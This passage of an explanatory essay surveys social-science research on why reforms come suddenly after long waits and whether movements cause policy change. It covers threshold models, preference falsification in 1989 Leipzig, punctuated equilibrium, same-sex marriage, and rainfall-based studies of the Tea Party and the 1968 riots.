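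### What can one pair of campaigns show?

The five advantages of the repeal campaign (rich backers, existing opposition, a simpler demand, a visible failure and a crisis) arrived in the same few years, so the national case can't show which ones were necessary. Eight of the 13 states with prohibition laws in the 1850s had given them up by 1863, without the du Ponts, the Depression or a national organization like the AAPA. They did have many drinkers, and sellers openly evaded the laws. This suggests that existing opposition and poor enforcement can be enough to undo a ban on a popular habit within about ten years. The comparison is imperfect, because the Civil War weakened the temperance movement at the same time and a state law is much easier to repeal than a constitutional amendment.

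The repeal of Prohibition is also an unusual case to generalize from. The Eighteenth is the only one of the Constitution's 27 amendments that the country has repealed, and people study its repeal because it succeeded. The lawyer Clarence Darrow, who opposed Prohibition, had predicted that it would last forever because 13 dry states could block repeal. He was wrong about Prohibition, but 13 states can still block the repeal of any amendment.

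Reforms can also be lost without repeal, as when southern states evaded the Fifteenth Amendment. Counting only formal repeals would therefore make reforms look more secure than they are.

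## Why does change often come suddenly after a long wait?

In 1929 even a prominent opponent of Prohibition thought repeal was impossible, and four years later the states ratified it. Suffragists and British abolitionists also went years without apparent progress, and then won quickly. Social scientists have suggested that people may wait for others to act first, or hide what they want until it is safe to say so, and that governments may ignore a problem for years and then deal with it all at once. If any of these explanations is right, a movement can be close to winning without anyone being able to tell.

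### One person in a crowd of a hundred

Joining a riot is less risky when many others have joined, because the police can arrest only so many people. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter therefore gave each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. He imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot.

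If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. A reporter would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

In general, if r(t) is the share of people taking part at step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then r(t+1) = F(r(t)). Participation stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this rule to crowds whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the standard deviation, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six. When the standard deviation passed about 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100.

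Chance also matters. If crowds of 100 gather at random from a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent, 37 percent of them will have nobody willing to start a riot. Another 14 percent will have one starter and nobody willing to follow. So about half the crowds will produce at most one rioter, and the other half may produce many more, even though the city's grievances are the same.

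Granovetter thought the model also applied to strikes, voting and the spread of new practices. Its simple form assumes that everyone can see what everyone else is doing, which is truer of a crowd in a square than of a national movement.

### The 25 percent experiment

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested whether a determined minority can overturn an established habit. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed them a picture of a face, and each person typed a name for it. Partners earned ten cents each if they typed the same name and lost ten cents each if they didn't. Players saw only their own partner's choice, but every group soon settled on one name.

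The researchers then had accomplices in each group start using a different name and stick to it. In five groups the accomplices made up at most 21 percent of the players, and on average only 6 percent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the other five they made up 25 to 31 percent, and at least 72 percent of the other players switched. In one pair of groups, having one more accomplice was enough to change the outcome.

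A computer model by Centola and colleagues put the tipping point at about 24 percent, but the figure depended on their assumptions. It was only a little over 10 percent if people remembered just their last four encounters, and 40 percent if they remembered the last 100. If people liked the new option twice as much as the old one, a minority of less than 10 percent could win. The researchers warn that 25 percent is not a universal tipping point.

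The experiment is a particularly poor guide to politics. The players had no reason to prefer one name to another, and nobody organized to defend the old one, whereas slaveholders and distillers had a great deal to lose. The accomplices could meet anyone in the group, but activists mostly talk to people who already agree with them. Changing a law also takes a majority in a legislature or a court, and winning one may require support from far more than a quarter of the people whose opinions matter, or far fewer if the public is indifferent.

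The failures are more useful for judging real movements. In an interview for Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution*, Centola said that a minority of 24 percent sees very little effect. Its members may give up because they can't tell that they are one or two people short.

### Why 1989 came as a surprise

In June 1953 half a million East Germans rose against their communist government, which put down the revolt. The country then had no mass demonstrations for 36 years. Weekly protests began in Leipzig in September 1989, and the Berlin Wall fell on November 9.

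The economist Timur Kuran had presented a theory of such surprises in March 1988. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) starts from preference falsification, which is when social pressure leads people to state a view in public that differs from the one they hold in private. In his model, each person chooses whether to publicly support the government or the opposition. Each side rewards its supporters, and the reward grows as more people join. People also lose something by choosing against their private view, and they lose more if they hold that view strongly. The people who hate the government most therefore switch first, and each switch makes the next one easier.

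In one of Kuran's examples, nobody publicly opposes the government at first. If people expect less than 50 percent of the public to back the opposition, they stay silent, but if they expect more, its public support grows to 80 percent. Kuran then makes the opposition better at rewarding its supporters, without changing anyone's private views. The tipping point falls to 20 percent, and if people expect more support than that, everyone joins the opposition. Public opposition starts at zero in both cases, so the two governments would look equally secure to an observer.

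In Kuran's model, discontent alone can't start a revolution. He describes a case in which 20 percent of people fully support the opposition's program, but none of them say so because no one else does.

Kuran supported the theory with failed forecasts. In September 1977 a CIA study judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he fled 16 months later. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Lenin, speaking in Switzerland at the start of 1917, predicted that his generation would die before Russia had its revolution. Kuran thinks the French and Iranian revolutions began largely because the governments had relaxed their repression, which made opposition safer.

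He later used the same model to explain Eastern Europe in 1989. The table gives estimated attendance at some of Leipzig's Monday demonstrations. The early figures come from the Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* and Museum in der Runden Ecke's *September 25, 1989*, and the October 9 figure comes from the City of Leipzig's *The Peaceful Revolution*.

| Date in 1989 | Estimated attendance |
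|---|---|
| September 4 | 1,200 |
| September 25 | 5,000 |
| October 9 | 70,000 |
| October 16 | 120,000 |
| October 23 | 250,000 to 320,000 |
| November 6 | More than 300,000 |

Attendance estimates for the Leipzig demonstrations are rough. For October 23, 1989, German History in Documents and Images' *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)* gives 250,000, while Swarthmore College gives 320,000. Even so, attendance clearly grew more than a hundredfold in seven weeks. On October 9, armed security forces did not shoot at the demonstrators, so later crowds had good reason to think that marching had become safer.

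The political scientist Susanne Lohmann put more weight on information than on safety. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, she analyzed 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991. In her account, other East Germans learned something new from each large turnout about how bad the regime was. Once most people knew how bad it was, they learned little from further marches, and the demonstrations slowly died out.

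Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, also showed that the same people with the same grievances can have very different chances of overthrowing a regime. In her model, ten people will overthrow a regime if at least three of them revolt. Each compares the cost of revolting with the chance that taking part will decide the outcome. The equations have three solutions, in which each person's chance of revolting is zero, 3.6 percent or 28 percent, and the regime's chance of falling is zero, about 0.5 percent or about 57 percent. The model does not determine which of the three will occur, so even perfect knowledge of people's grievances would not be enough to predict a revolt.

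### Long stability and short bursts

Thresholds and hidden preferences explain why crowds appear suddenly, but a reform also has to get through a government. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described policy change as a punctuated equilibrium, in which short periods of large change break up long periods of stability. They borrowed the term from biologists who argued that species change little for long periods and then change quickly.

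Congress can't consider every issue at once, so it leaves most of them to specialized committees and agencies, which usually work closely with the interests they regulate and make only small adjustments. Baumgartner and Jones argue that outsiders can break up such an arrangement in two ways. They can redefine the issue, changing what people think it is about, or take it to another venue, such as a court, a state government or a different committee. The two reinforce each other, because a new definition gives new officials a reason to claim the issue, and those officials then publicize the new definition.

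Nuclear power is one of their main examples. In the 1950s most Americans who thought about it associated it with progress and cheap electricity. A single agency and a friendly congressional committee controlled it. By the early 1970s critics had redefined it as a safety issue and were fighting it in licensing hearings, courts and state governments. Congress broke up the agency in 1974 and abolished the committee in 1977. By the end of the decade utilities had stopped ordering reactors.

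British abolitionists had done something similar in 1806, when they got a partial ban on the slave trade through Parliament as a war measure.

The main statistical evidence comes from budgets. If lawmakers adjusted each program in proportion to many separate pieces of news, the yearly percentage changes should roughly follow a bell curve. Jones and Baumgartner examined federal spending categories since 1947 and found far too many tiny and huge changes for a bell curve, and too few moderate ones. Uneven attention could produce this pattern. Suppose, as an invented example, that Congress looks closely at a program only one year in ten, and that the budget typically changes by about 30 percent in that year and about 5 percent in the others. Changes of more than 32 percent would then be about 11 times as common as in a bell curve with the same overall spread.

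But the pattern could also come from pooling programs that are always volatile, such as disaster relief, with programs that are nearly always steady, such as pensions. That would produce many tiny changes and many huge ones even if no program ever went from calm to upheaval. Comparisons of different stages of government in the United States, Belgium and Denmark more strongly suggest that institutions hold back pressure and then release it. Changes in news coverage and election results were closer to a bell curve than changes in laws and budgets, which have to pass through more steps. Still, budget changes show only that large shifts are rare, not when a particular one will come.

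### Same-sex marriage, 1970–2015

In May 1970 Jack Baker and Michael McConnell applied for a marriage license in Minneapolis, and the clerk refused. The state's highest court ruled against them in 1971, and the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed their appeal the next year. Couples in Kentucky and Washington state also sued and lost. For the next two decades few gay organizations made marriage a priority. Many were fighting sodomy laws, job discrimination and, later, AIDS, and some activists did not want marriage at all.

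In May 1993 Hawaii's Supreme Court ruled that refusing marriage licenses to same-sex couples was sex discrimination, and that the state would need a compelling reason to justify it. No couple married as a result. In 1996, when Gallup found that 27 percent of Americans supported same-sex marriage, Congress voted by large majorities to deny it federal recognition. Hawaii's voters amended their constitution in 1998 to let the legislature restrict marriage to opposite-sex couples.

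In May 2004, after a ruling by its highest court, Massachusetts became the first state where same-sex couples could marry. Opponents could not undo the ruling quickly, because a constitutional amendment needed approval from two successive legislatures before it reached the voters. The lawyers who brought the case had considered this when they chose where to sue. But voters in 13 other states amended their constitutions to ban same-sex marriage that year.

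| January 1 | States where same-sex couples could marry |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 1 |
| 2009 | 2 |
| 2011 | 5 |
| 2013 | 9 |
| 2014 | 16 |
| 2015 | 35 |

The count for 2014 leaves out Utah, where same-sex couples could marry for only 17 days before the Supreme Court put the ruling that allowed it on hold. On June 26, 2015, the Court extended the right to marry to same-sex couples in every state in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, by five votes to four. Gallup had found 60 percent support for same-sex marriage the month before.

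The wait for same-sex marriage in the United States was 45 years from the first marriage license application, 42 from the founding of the National Gay Task Force in 1973, and 22 from the Hawaii ruling. Freedom to Marry, the national group that ran the final campaign, had existed for only 12 years.

Courts produced most of the jump. In June 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the main part of the 1996 federal law, and federal judges used that ruling's reasoning to overturn one state ban after another. On October 6, 2014, the justices declined to hear appeals from five states. This left the rulings there in place and soon led to same-sex marriage in six more states covered by the same federal appeals courts. Eighteen of the 19 states added in 2014 came through federal courts.

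Baumgartner and Jones's theory fits the campaign for same-sex marriage best. Advocates moved from federal to state courts after 1972 and returned to federal courts once state victories had changed the issue. Around 2010 they also began to define the issue in terms of love and commitment instead of the legal benefits of marriage.

Preference falsification fits same-sex marriage less well. Many gay people did hide their lives, and each person who stopped hiding probably made it easier for others. But the voters who approved bans on same-sex marriage between 1998 and 2012 used secret ballots, so they had no social reason to hide support for it. Most opponents were sincere, and they later changed their minds or younger voters replaced them. Kuran's model works better for governments that punish dissent, and perhaps for politicians, such as legislators who drank but voted for Prohibition.

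### Do laws usually spread between states this way?

If sudden change after a long wait is a general pattern, it should show in other laws that states adopted one by one.

| Law | Quiet period | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Full voting rights for women | No new state, 1897–1909 | 11 states, 1910–1918 |
| Repeal of bans on interracial marriage | No repeal, 1888–1947 | 14 states, 1948–1967, then a Supreme Court ruling for the other 16 |
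| Legal recreational marijuana | No state before 2012, 40 years after California's voters first rejected it | 24 states, 2012–2023 |
| Equal Rights Amendment | None | 30 states in 1972–1973, five more by 1977, then none until 2017 |

Long quiet periods are common in these cases, but sudden breakthroughs are less common. States repealed their bans on interracial marriage at a fairly steady rate of about three every four years until the Supreme Court struck down the rest in June 1967. Marijuana laws spread to about two states a year. The number of dry states grew faster, from three to 23 in ten years. In the two marriage cases, the sharpest jump came from federal courts, which can change the law in many states at once, so it may reflect how courts work more than a cascade among the public.

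The Equal Rights Amendment, which would guarantee equal rights regardless of sex, shows that a fast start does not always lead to victory. Congress passed it in March 1972, and 30 of the required 38 states ratified it within a year. Opponents then organized, and it was still three states short when the deadline passed in 1982.

These five laws, counting same-sex marriage, are not a random sample. People remember them because they were controversial, and four of them spread widely. In *Policy Diffusion Dynamics in America* (2010), Graeme Boushey compared more than a hundred policies and found that some moved gradually from state to state while others spread across the country in a few years. A sudden breakthrough is therefore one common pattern among several.

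### Can these models explain any date?

A skeptic could say that these theories can explain any outcome once it is known, because a movement's success is taken as proof that it passed its tipping point and its failure as proof that it hasn't reached it yet. Thresholds can't be observed directly, and Granovetter conceded that inferring them from the order in which people acted would be a "tautological procedure."

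He also described a way around the problem. David Dozier studied when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. He used 18 villages to estimate how thresholds varied with women's characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. When those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, the threshold model predicted adoption much better than ordinary statistical methods. Otherwise it did no better. But Dozier could not have measured some of the characteristics in advance, so his predictions were not quite forecasts.

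In Granovetter's model, people join a protest because others have joined, but a crowd can also form because many people react separately to the same events. Max Weber observed that when many people on a street put up their umbrellas at once, they are usually reacting to the rain and not to each other. East Germans in 1989 were exposed to the same news, including Hungary's opening of its border with Austria and signs that Soviet troops would not intervene. Rising attendance in Leipzig is therefore consistent with both explanations, and distinguishing them would require evidence that people marched because others had marched.

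Interviews conducted afterward are weak evidence for this. In late 1990 researchers asked 1,300 Leipzig residents what they had believed in the autumn of 1989, and many said they had thought their own participation mattered. Lohmann doubted that they would have given the same answer if the revolution had failed. Historians face a similar problem. According to the New York Review of Books, Poles like to credit the Polish pope for 1989, while Germans and Hungarians credit the Hungarian reformers who let East Germans escape.

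Kuran's theory has the advantage of predating the revolutions of 1989, but it did not specify a country or a year. Its main prediction is that such events will keep surprising people. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, he listed the Arab Spring, Brexit and Donald Trump's election as later examples. Counting surprises is a weak test, though, because nobody counts the surprises that could have happened and didn't. Rasmusen (1998), reviewing Kuran's book on the subject, noted that Kuran makes little use of his formal model when he discusses actual cases. Rasmusen suggested that political scientists could do better by estimating public and private opinion separately during the weeks of upheaval.

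*When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* simulated Kuran's theory on a computer and produced cascades that were rare but sweeping, as in real politics, but only after adding details that Kuran had left open, including how much citizens know about people beyond their own surroundings. Punctuated equilibrium has passed a somewhat harder test, because the budget figures could have contradicted it by following a bell curve, but they did not.

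### What a record without victories can tell a forecaster

A movement that has won nothing for 20 years may still be close to success. In Centola's experiment, minorities just below the tipping point had almost as little success as those well below it. Still, a long wait without progress is some evidence that a movement's chances are low. Suppose that half of all movements have a 10 percent chance of winning each year and half have a 1 percent chance. After 20 years, only about 13 percent of the movements that have not yet won will be ones with a 10 percent chance.

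That calculation assumes that each movement's chances stay the same. But a movement's chances can rise before it wins anything, for example if it gains supporters who keep their views private or if a court becomes friendlier. A forecaster therefore needs to look at things that can change before the law does, such as anonymous polls, recruitment and the rules for taking the issue to a new venue. Even these mostly indicate only that a breakthrough has become possible. If Goldstone was right that crises determine when movements succeed, the forecaster would also have to predict the crisis.

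Same-sex marriage was hard to forecast even with good data on private opinion. Support in Gallup polls rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 40 percent in 2009, or one point a year. At that rate it would have reached 50 percent in 2019 and 60 percent in 2029, but Gallup recorded a majority in 2011 and 60 percent in 2015.

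## Do movements cause policy change or follow public opinion?

Gallup recorded majority support for same-sex marriage in 2011, four years before the Supreme Court extended it to every state. Campaigners may have persuaded the public, whose views then influenced judges and legislators. But opinion might have shifted without them, for example because younger voters replaced older ones. In that case the 45 years between the first license application and the ruling would mostly measure how long public opinion took to change. Social scientists disagree about which account is usually right.

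### Protest, opinion or circumstances

Amenta and colleagues name Piven, and Baumgartner writing with Christine Mahoney, among the scholars who think movements are generally effective and account for most important political change. In this view, governments have little attention to spare, and people without money or allies rarely get a hearing by ordinary means, but they can empty buses, fill jails or close factories until officials act. Piven and Cloward argued that poor people gain most when they disrupt institutions while elections are unstable, because leaders who fear losing office will spend money to restore calm.

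A defender of this view can also argue that the public may not see an issue as urgent until protesters force attention to it. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) reports that about 5 percent of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem in December 1962, and 48 percent did by the middle of 1963, after the Birmingham campaign.

The sociologist Paul Burstein reasoned that politicians need votes, so a legislator who pleases a few thousand marchers but angers the majority risks her seat. A movement should therefore influence her only when it tells her something about what voters want. Most earlier research on whether policy follows opinion had examined issues that were already controversial. For *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress* (2014), Burstein drew a random sample of policy proposals instead. He found that the public could get what it wanted, but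 mainly on the few issues it noticed. Most other issues drew so little political activity that organized groups hardly mattered either.

Studies may overestimate the effect of public opinion on policy because pollsters ask about issues that interest the public, and those are the issues on which voters are most likely to punish legislators who ignore them. Burstein notes that Benjamin Page, a political scientist who had long believed opinion had a strong effect, came to think that key studies had overestimated that effect for this reason.

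Burstein later became more skeptical. His 2024 preprint, *The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy*, which had not been peer reviewed, covers articles from 68 journals between 2000 and 2020 that estimated the effects of both opinion and advocacy. Most often, neither influenced policy. He also warned that the researchers showed so little interest in generalizing that nobody can tell whether their findings hold for democracies as a whole.

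Some of these null results may come from weak tests. *Why Do Lobbying, Protest, and Other Forms of Advocacy Often Fail* (2020) concludes that the estimates probably depend on how researchers measure advocacy and policy, how little advocacy there is on many issues, and whether researchers also consider public opinion.

The third position, political mediation, holds that a movement's influence depends on the political circumstances in which it acts. A movement needs many committed people and plausible claims, but officials will usually help only if they see some benefit to themselves, such as new voters or support for their agency. Limited protest may be enough when the party in power and the responsible agency already sympathize. When they don't, a movement has to threaten something officials value, which is often their jobs. For a far-reaching national reform in the United States, Amenta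 and colleagues think a movement is likely to need all of the following:

1. a favorable balance of power between the parties
2. an issue that is already on the agenda
3. a large and well-organized membership
4. claims that officials and the public find credible
5. assertive action, such as campaigning for friendly legislators and against hostile ones

Mediation goes beyond the widely accepted point that circumstances matter. Unlike the other two positions, it holds that the same tactic should work well in some settings and badly in others. It also predicts that a movement can do everything right for decades and still achieve nothing.

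### What 54 cases add up to

Amenta and colleagues collected every article on movements' influence over government that appeared in four leading sociology journals and the specialist journal *Mobilization* between 2001 and 2009. The 45 articles covered 54 cases, each a movement or a movement organization.

| Influence on the outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 18 | 33% |
| Modest | 20 | 37% |
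| Weak | 12 | 22% |
| None | 3 | 6% |
| Negative | 1 | 2% |

This appears to favor Piven. In 45 of the 54 cases, the movement still had an effect after the researchers controlled for other possible causes, either statistically or by comparing carefully chosen cases.

The reviewers did not accept that reading, mainly because of which movements scholars had chosen to study. Labor, Black civil rights and feminism accounted for 24 of the 54 cases, and they ranked first, second and fourth among American movements in *New York Times* coverage over the twentieth century. Influence was weak or absent in three of those 24 cases (12.5 percent), and weak, absent or negative in 13 of the other 30 (43 percent).

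The 43 percent figure may understate how often smaller American movements had little or no positive influence. Eleven of those 30 cases are in a mixed category of foreign and miscellaneous movements, where only one showed weak influence. The other 19 involve smaller American movements such as environmentalism, gay rights and opposition to war, and in 12 of them (63 percent) the influence was weak, absent or negative. The sample is small, but it suggests that the typical American movement has much less influence than the famous ones.

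The type of outcome studied also matters. Forty of the 54 cases concerned a single policy, and only ten covered several laws or all the legislation on a movement's main issue. A researcher who picks one law that a movement wanted and Congress passed has a good chance of finding that the movement influenced it, but will learn little about how the movement fared on its other goals.

In 47 of the 50 cases with a positive effect, the size of the effect depended on something else. It varied with which party held power in 18 cases, with the movement's tactics in 11, and with the stage of legislation in six. This supports mediation, but 47 out of 50 probably overstates how regular the pattern is. Researchers looked for such dependence in 49 of the 54 cases, and a scholar who tries enough combinations of party, tactic and stage will find some that matter by chance.

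One study found that the women's suffrage movement had no effect in the states where it was mobilized, because conditions there helped it recruit but did not help it influence legislators. John Skrentny found that Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians gained from the Labor Department's affirmative action rules, which favored certain groups in hiring, although their organizations had done little to get them. White ethnic groups campaigned to be included but failed because of how officials saw them. A group's gains from a policy therefore don't show that its organizations won them.

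### The Townsend Plan

Amenta has studied the Townsend movement more closely than any other. Its plan for pensions of $200 a month never became law, but he argues that the movement greatly affected old-age policy at some times and in some states.

The Townsend Plan gained almost a million members very quickly in 1934, but its success at recruiting did not carry over to Congress. Its recruiting leaders often clashed with its lobbyists and election strategists, who had too few staff, and the organization could not present coherent testimony. Its demand for $200 pensions, far more than most workers earned, attracted elderly supporters but also hurt the movement. Opponents used the $200 figure to turn the public against it, even though the bill the movement sponsored offered smaller pensions. In 1939 the House rejected the Townsend bill by about three to one.

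The movement did better in elections. In research that Amenta and colleagues summarize, candidates it endorsed were more likely to win where it had more members, and legislators it had endorsed significantly increased spending on old-age programs. Senators' votes on a major pension bill also depended partly on the movement's work in elections. Amenta found that the movement's influence varied greatly over the years while its message stayed much the same. This fits mediation, because the message alone can't explain the changes in influence.

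The Townsend movement deserves less credit for the start of Social Security. It was only months old in June 1934, when President Roosevelt appointed a committee to design a program. Its growth later that year may have made Congress more willing to pass the Social Security Act, but it can't have brought the issue to the president's attention.

To show that a movement mattered in a case like this, a historian has to find that it changed leaders' plans, the content of a bill, the votes of key legislators, or the speed or manner in which officials carried out the law. The Townsend evidence is strongest on votes and spending, where it points to many small gains over several years. No single date marks the movement's success, so any one figure for how long it took to succeed would be arbitrary.

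### Rain on tax day

Case studies cannot easily show that a protest caused a policy, because both can result from the same shift in opinion. A conservative county will have bigger conservative rallies and elect more conservative politicians, even if the rallies accomplish nothing. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used the weather to avoid this problem.

The Tea Party was a conservative movement that began in 2009 in opposition to government spending after the financial crisis. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended its rallies across the country on April 15, 2009, the tax filing deadline. The organizers had set the date in advance, and rain reduces attendance at rallies. The researchers therefore compared places that were equally likely to have rain in April, some of which got at least a tenth of an inch that day while others stayed dry. Rain served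 as an instrumental variable, as fertility rates did in Williamson's study of nonviolent campaigns. If rain affected politics only by keeping people at home, any later difference between the wet and dry places must come from the rallies.

Places that stayed dry on the day of the rallies had stronger local Tea Party groups afterward. Their representatives in Congress voted more conservatively, and their Democratic incumbents were more likely to retire. In the 2010 elections, an extra 0.1 percent of the population at the rallies raised the Republican share of the vote by 1.9 percentage points. The effect on members of Congress did not fade. Madestam and colleagues took this as evidence against Lohmann's theory that protest works by giving people information, since politicians in wet districts should eventually have learned the same things in other ways. They thought the rallies worked by bringing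 together activists who then organized and persuaded their neighbors.

The Tea Party study is the best evidence that protest can change votes and policy by itself, but its estimate looks too large. *Do protests work?*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum whose writer has donated to a group that organizes protests, reports the study's figures. Rain reduced the Republican vote by an amount equal to about 1.04 percent of the population, or about 12.6 votes for each protester it kept away. This implies that for every 10,000 residents, rain kept away only about eight protesters but reduced the Republican vote by about 104. If each protester at all the rallies added 12.6 votes, even the lowest attendance estimate would make the rallies responsible for about 5.5 million votes, roughly one in eight of those that Republican candidates for the House received in 2010. Some of those votes probably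 had other causes.

*Do protests work?* also points out that rain lowered the Republican vote without raising the Democratic vote. This suggests the rallies mostly got existing sympathizers to the polls. If so, they affected turnout more than beliefs, and legislators who moved right afterward were responding to a different electorate.

### Riots and the election of 1968

Wasow applied similar methods to Black-led protests in the 1960s. He treated a county as exposed to protest if at least ten people had taken part, or police had arrested at least ten, within 100 miles during the two years before an election. He chose that distance because local news organizations might cover events that far away. He followed the same counties through the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. Among counties that were at least 90 percent white, nonviolent protest nearby raised the Democratic vote share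 by about 1.6 percentage points. Protests in which protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

Violence might have been more likely where white voters were already leaving the Democrats, so he also used rainfall to estimate the effect of violence. After an assassin killed Martin Luther King Jr. on April 4, 1968, violent protests broke out in 137 places, about 95 percent of them within a week. Rain during that week made violence less likely. By this estimate, the violence cut the Democratic vote share in mostly white counties by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points. Rain in the days before the assassination, or after April 10, had no significant relationship with the vote.

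Hubert Humphrey, the Democratic candidate, lost narrowly to Richard Nixon that November. Wasow simulated the election 10,000 times without the April violence by adding about two points to Humphrey's share in each exposed county. Humphrey won about 75 percent of the simulations. In the most common result, he gained Delaware, Illinois, Missouri, New Jersey and Ohio and finished with 275 electoral votes, five more than he needed. Losing any of the four larger states would have left him without a majority. The simulation also takes every extra Humphrey vote from Nixon, though some might have come from the segregationist George Wallace. The claim that the violence tipped the election is therefore plausible but fragile.

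The study has stronger evidence on the order of events. Each year from 1964 to 1967, members of Congress began talking about riots after the violence rose. Opinion on civil rights was flat or falling in the months before presidential elections, so candidates' campaigns don't seem to have been leading it. Civil rights organizers also often held protests in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news.

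The rainfall evidence covers only violent protests. Wasow's finding that nonviolent protests helped the Democrats depends on ordinary comparisons between counties, which are more prone to error. Wasow found that violence hurt the Democrats, but Ryan Enos and two co-authors concluded that rioting in Los Angeles brought out some voters and moved local results in a liberal direction on certain education measures. Enos warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying the 1968 results to the present, because racial tension was then near its peak for the century and the destruction was far greater.

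### How far to trust the weather

Rainfall studies have come under heavier criticism since then. Mellon (2025), in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, argues that the method's popularity undermines it. Researchers have used weather to isolate the effects of many things, and each study implies another route by which rain could affect politics. Mellon reviewed 289 studies and listed 194 possible violations of the assumption that rain affects the outcome only through the cause being studied. Rain's plausible effects through other routes were often large enough to overturn published results.

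A separate problem is that neighboring counties get the same rain, so a thousand wet counties may reflect only a few independent storms. *Spurious Weather Effects* shows in simulations that standard tests can find a nonexistent effect in up to 99 percent of cases.

The Tea Party study holds up fairly well against both criticisms. Its researchers reran the analysis with rain on other dates between 1980 and 2008, and none had a cumulative effect as large as April 15, 2009. This answers the criticism about storms, because rain on the other dates fell in similar clusters. It also partly answers Mellon's criticism, because if rain changed votes through farm incomes or people's moods, rain on other April days should have done so too. A study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests did worse. According to *Do protests work?*, six of its nine test periods showed a significant "effect" of rain when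 the protests were not taking place.

The broadest recent evidence comes from *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (Gethin and Pons, 2024). Gethin and Pons examined nearly all American protests from 2017 to 2022 and identified 14 waves, on subjects from gun control to immigration. They tracked internet activity, surveys, election results and politicians' behavior before and after each wave began, and compared places with more and less protest. The protests generated a lot of online interest but had minimal effects on opinion, votes or laws.

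The exception was the wave of protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, which increased support for the Democrats and legislative activity on racial issues. Gethin and Pons infer that protest has more impact when it breaks rules than when it follows them. One exception in 14 is weak evidence for this, since the 2020 protests were also unusually large and took place during a pandemic. Their finding that protest rarely causes a backlash unless it turns violent agrees with Wasow's.

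These results may conflict less with the Tea Party findings than they appear to, because a study that looks for changes around the start of a wave will miss effects that come from years of organizing. *Do protests work?* describes research by Hungerman and Moorthy, who found that rain on the first Earth Day, April 22, 1970, predicted weaker support for environmental protection in surveys taken from 1977 to 1993. It also predicted more birth defects about ten years later, presumably because less environmental activism left more pollution. If these findings are sound, a single day of demonstrations was still having effects years later.

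Movements can also change opinion slowly or not at all. Amenta and Polletta (2019) report in *The Cultural Impacts of Social Movements* that white southerners were more supportive of sit-ins in counties that had them. Protest against the Vietnam War did not shift opinion, and the campaign to freeze nuclear weapons produced a backlash. Opinion sometimes followed politicians. Public support for the Equal Rights Amendment fell in Oklahoma after the legislature rejected it, so a poll taken after a vote may partly reflect the vote's effect.

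### When the reform comes first

A law can also create the movement that later gets credit for it. *Political reform and the historical trajectories of U.S. social movements* (Amenta, Caren and Stobaugh, 2012) tested this with about 600,000 *New York Times* and *Washington Post* articles that mentioned national organizations in the 34 largest American movement families of the twentieth century. Changes in political institutions, the party in power and policy greatly influenced how much coverage a movement received, and explained it better than standard theories of political opportunity.

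Reforms can strengthen movements by giving people something to defend, an official to petition or a legal right to organize. Union leaders founded the Steel Workers Organizing Committee, for example, a year after the Wagner Act protected the right to organize. Feminists founded the National Organization for Women in 1966, partly because the government was not enforcing the ban on sex discrimination in employment Congress had passed two years earlier.

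The newspaper study can't prove that reforms enlarged the movements, because reporters may write more about labor organizations when Congress is debating labor laws, even if membership hasn't changed. But the Steel Workers Organizing Committee and the National Organization for Women did not exist before the laws in question, so some of the increase in coverage must reflect real growth in the movements.

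### What the years would then measure

If Piven is right, how long a movement takes to succeed mostly depends on how long people need to organize enough disruption, and a better campaign should win sooner. Five of the six civil rights protests with known waits for a major federal response got one within a year, which gives this view some support. Goldstone's finding that tactics made no difference to the timing of success counts against it.

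If legislators follow opinion, a forecaster learns very little from the founding date of the first organization. The useful dates are when a majority came to favor the reform and when that majority began to care about it. Same-sex marriage fits this pattern reasonably well, with four years between the first Gallup majority and the national ruling. Interracial marriage does not fit, because the Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans in 1967, and a year later Gallup found that only 20 percent of Americans approved of marriages between Black and white people. Some who disapproved may still have opposed a ban, but the Court was plainly not waiting for the public. Polls can't show whether abolition, the factory acts, women's suffrage and the adoption of Prohibition fit the pattern, because modern opinion polling began only in the 1930s.

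According to political mediation theory, how long a movement takes depends on how often the necessary conditions coincide. A movement can largely control three of Amenta's five conditions (its organization, claims and tactics), but not the balance of parties or the agenda. Suppose those last two are each favorable in one year out of three, independently. Both will be favorable in about one year out of nine, so a movement that always has the other three in place will wait nine years on average. A movement that has them in place only half the time will wait 18. In practice the two conditions often come together, because a friendly government puts the movement's issues on the agenda and may stay in power for several years. Long waits would then end in clusters of laws, as they did in 1964 and 1965.

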